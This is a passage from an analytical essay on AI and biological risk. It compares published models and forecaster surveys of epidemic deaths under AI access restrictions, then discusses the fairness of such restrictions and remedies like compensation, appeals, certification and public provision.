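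Most of the forecasters thought modern medicine had made such epidemics less likely. Even at a tenth of the historical rate, losing one point of defence would still lead to about 340 more deaths a year from natural epidemics. This may be the strongest reason to avoid slowing vaccine research, and a comparison of only attacks and accidents would leave it out.

### Published models of the risk

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses only two quantities, the number of actors able to end civilisation and the yearly chance that each one does. If the actors are independent and neither number changes, the median time until civilisation ends is about

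0.7 ÷ (N × p)

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies this to about 180,000 people with sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median time until that happened would be 3.8 years. If an attack also took a billion dollars, only 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the median would be 251 years. Both medians rest on an assumed chance per person, so they mainly illustrate how much the risk depends on what an attacker needs.

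Sotos assumes that better defences reduce the number of actors who can succeed, whereas in the formula above they reduce deaths. Sotos also suggests dividing the actors into groups, each with its own parameter values, as the split between small and large actors does.

Righetti's model is the closest published equivalent to the small actors' half of the formula. It covers individuals and groups of up to five who deliberately try to start an epidemic, defined as one that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti estimated how many people could make a known virus without being stopped, how many of them would try each year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. The central estimates were 89,000 capable people, a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year, and 2.5 million deaths if one happened. This gave about 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a plausible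 range of 146 to 35,000.

Righetti then imagined an AI system that let another 10% of science and engineering graduates do the laboratory work and could also help plan an attack. The number of capable people rose to 981,000, the yearly chance to about 1% and expected deaths to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) gave median estimates of 2,000 deaths without such a system and 8,000 with it. They had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

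The figure of 2,000 is the median of many simulations. The mean is a better measure of expected deaths, and it would be about four times as high if the uncertainty is as skewed as its range suggests.

Righetti's AI scenario and the base case both have about a million capable small actors and about one epidemic a century, but the AI scenario has 2.5 million deaths instead of 100,000. If a small actor's release would kill more than 500,000 people and the other values stay the same, restriction lowers R even with no defence left.

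The base case may therefore understate the benefit of restriction. It assumes that a large actor's release is ten times as deadly, but once a virus spreads by itself, the toll depends mostly on the virus, not on who released it. If both groups' releases were equally deadly, they would add equally to the total, and restriction would clearly lower it. The assumption is still defensible, because a state programme can collect and improve dangerous pathogens, while an amateur has to use whatever is easiest to make.

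The 90% reduction also needs support, because restricting AI can remove only the danger that AI adds. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 12,000 of the 14,000 deaths, or 86%. If AI gave attackers no help, restricting it would not prevent any deaths.

Expert surveys give some support for a large reduction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 experts' estimates of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept the leading models closed and well protected and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. Together, the two measures would thus remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The figures don't separate the effect of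 closing models from that of screening, which affects far fewer scientists than closing models does. They also measure only the chance of an epidemic, so they would hardly reflect the harm if restrictions delayed a vaccine.

Individual forecasters disagree widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of the eight-week laboratory trial with novices were available, and 65 of them again after they learned the results. The median chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. At Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that range runs from 125 to 25,000 deaths a year. The median gives 7,500, close to the base case's 7,700, but the range is so wide that the match is only weak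 support for the base case.

The forecasters had expected 27% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. After learning the result, the group lowered its median estimate of the risk slightly, to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the group only about doubled its estimate. The smaller increase is reasonable because laboratory skill is one obstacle among several and the survey counted accidents as well as attacks.

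Few published forecasts separate states from other attackers. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected 0.15 state attacks and 0.038 non-state attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050, a ratio of about four to one. The median expert expected none of either kind. If small actors added a quarter as much danger as large ones, instead of a tenth, restriction would lower R as long as defence stayed above about 15%. But the superforecasters made these forecasts before chatbots came into wide use, and did not include accidents.

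Estimates of accidents vary just as much. *Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics* extrapolates from the growth of research and estimates a 56–76% chance of at least one accidental pandemic in the next decade. That is probably too high because the calculation assumes that each unit of research stays equally risky. The tournament's forecasters expected only 0.5 to 0.68 laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050. The 1977 influenza, the one pandemic widely blamed on human error, fits the base case's rate of one large release a century, but a single event is consistent with any rate from one every 4,000 years to one every 18 years.

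| Quantity | What supports it | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number of small actors | Counts of graduates and published scientists | How many of them could really cause an epidemic |
| Chance per small actor | A short record of mostly failed plots | How many people would try, and whether their virus would spread |
| Number of large actors | Registers of laboratories | Secret programmes |
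| Chance per large actor | Reported accidents | Hidden accidents, and whether a state would attack |
| Deaths per release | Centuries of natural epidemics | The rare giant ones, and whether engineered viruses would be worse |
| Share prevented by defence | Experience with COVID-19 | The overall share, and how much of it small laboratories provide |
| Effect of restriction on institutions and defence | Historical examples | Its size, and for institutions even its direction |

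Righetti likewise considers the evidence strongest on the size of the relevant populations and the severity of epidemics, and weakest on how many people would turn to terrorism and whether their pathogens would work. Even the number of capable people is uncertain enough that the RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters to estimate it.

Better methods would help with some of this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends estimating the risk without AI, asking experts how particular test results would change each quantity in that estimate, and then running simulations that carry the uncertainty through to the total risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies these steps to biology and notes that general-purpose models and biological AI tools help at different stages of an attack. Neither Righetti nor Sotos models how an access rule would change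 institutions' behaviour or the speed of vaccine research, the two effects that decide whether restriction helps in the base case.

### Risk and fairness

A restriction that lowers total risk may still be unfair. Everyone gains a little safety, while scientists outside institutions, small companies and laboratories in poor countries lose much of their access. Sandbrink warned that giving some groups exclusive access to AI capabilities could deepen social inequality.

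Openness can also be unfair, because people who die in an epidemic never agreed to the risk, and countries with few hospitals and late vaccine deliveries would probably suffer most. Sierra Leone's public laboratory could lose a useful model through restriction, but the country may also be among those that most need the protection restriction provides.

One principle is that those who create the most risk should carry the heaviest duties. In the base case, making large actors 10% safer saves 700 lives a year, slightly more than making a million small ones 90% safer. Governments that accept those numbers should start with military and high-containment laboratories, but they rarely do, partly because they own many of these laboratories.

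Small laboratories would still need some rules. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the number of "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work with dangerous materials without proper safety procedures. It recommends making biosafety certification a condition of access to high-risk models. That could be fairer than requiring users to have an institutional employer, because an independent scientist can learn to work safely but can't easily get a job at a university. Certification would be fair only if small laboratories could afford it.

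*Compensation* would make the people who benefit from a restriction pay those who lose by it. Righetti values each life saved at about $8.75 million, a US government figure, which makes the 630 lives saved in the base case worth about $5.5 billion a year. If restriction cost 100,000 scientists $5,000 each, they would lose $500 million in total, so society could repay them in full and still be far better off. A levy on sales of restricted models to large institutions could raise the money.

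Deciding whom to pay is difficult. A scientist who never started a project because the forms looked hopeless has no proof of it, and anyone could make the same claim. Money also does not replace the treatment that the project might have produced.

*Appeals* correct individual mistakes, but they also let a few dangerous people try again. If an appeals body in the base case readmits applicants who account for 2% of the small actors' original danger, it adds 14 deaths a year. The readmitted scientists would have to improve defence by only about 0.14 percentage points to offset those deaths. A generous appeals system therefore does little net harm if even a few of the people it readmits do useful work on vaccines or diagnostics, though the harm grows when small actors are more dangerous.

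*Public provision* means that a government or charity supplies what a large institution would otherwise provide, such as a biosafety officer, insurance, secure computing and someone to vouch for the user. An office that cost $2 million a year and served 1,000 small laboratories would cost $2,000 per laboratory, a tenth of the $20,000 assumed earlier for a laboratory that handles an access programme on its own. Unlike compensation for lost access, public provision would give scientists the tool itself, so their work could strengthen defences.

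Steph Guerra, who led RAND's August 2026 report on AI and biological weapons, told Axios that large public projects should produce the biological data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse. This would combine restriction with new investment in research. The investment should start early because the hardest defences in RAND's plan would take more than four years to build, according to ScholarPeer.

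A public office would also be another gatekeeper, and it might favour applicants whose work suits the government or reject those who could embarrass it. An office in Washington or London has little reason to serve a laboratory in Freetown, so scientists in the poorest countries would probably need an international fund, paid for mainly by the countries whose companies and governments control access to the models.
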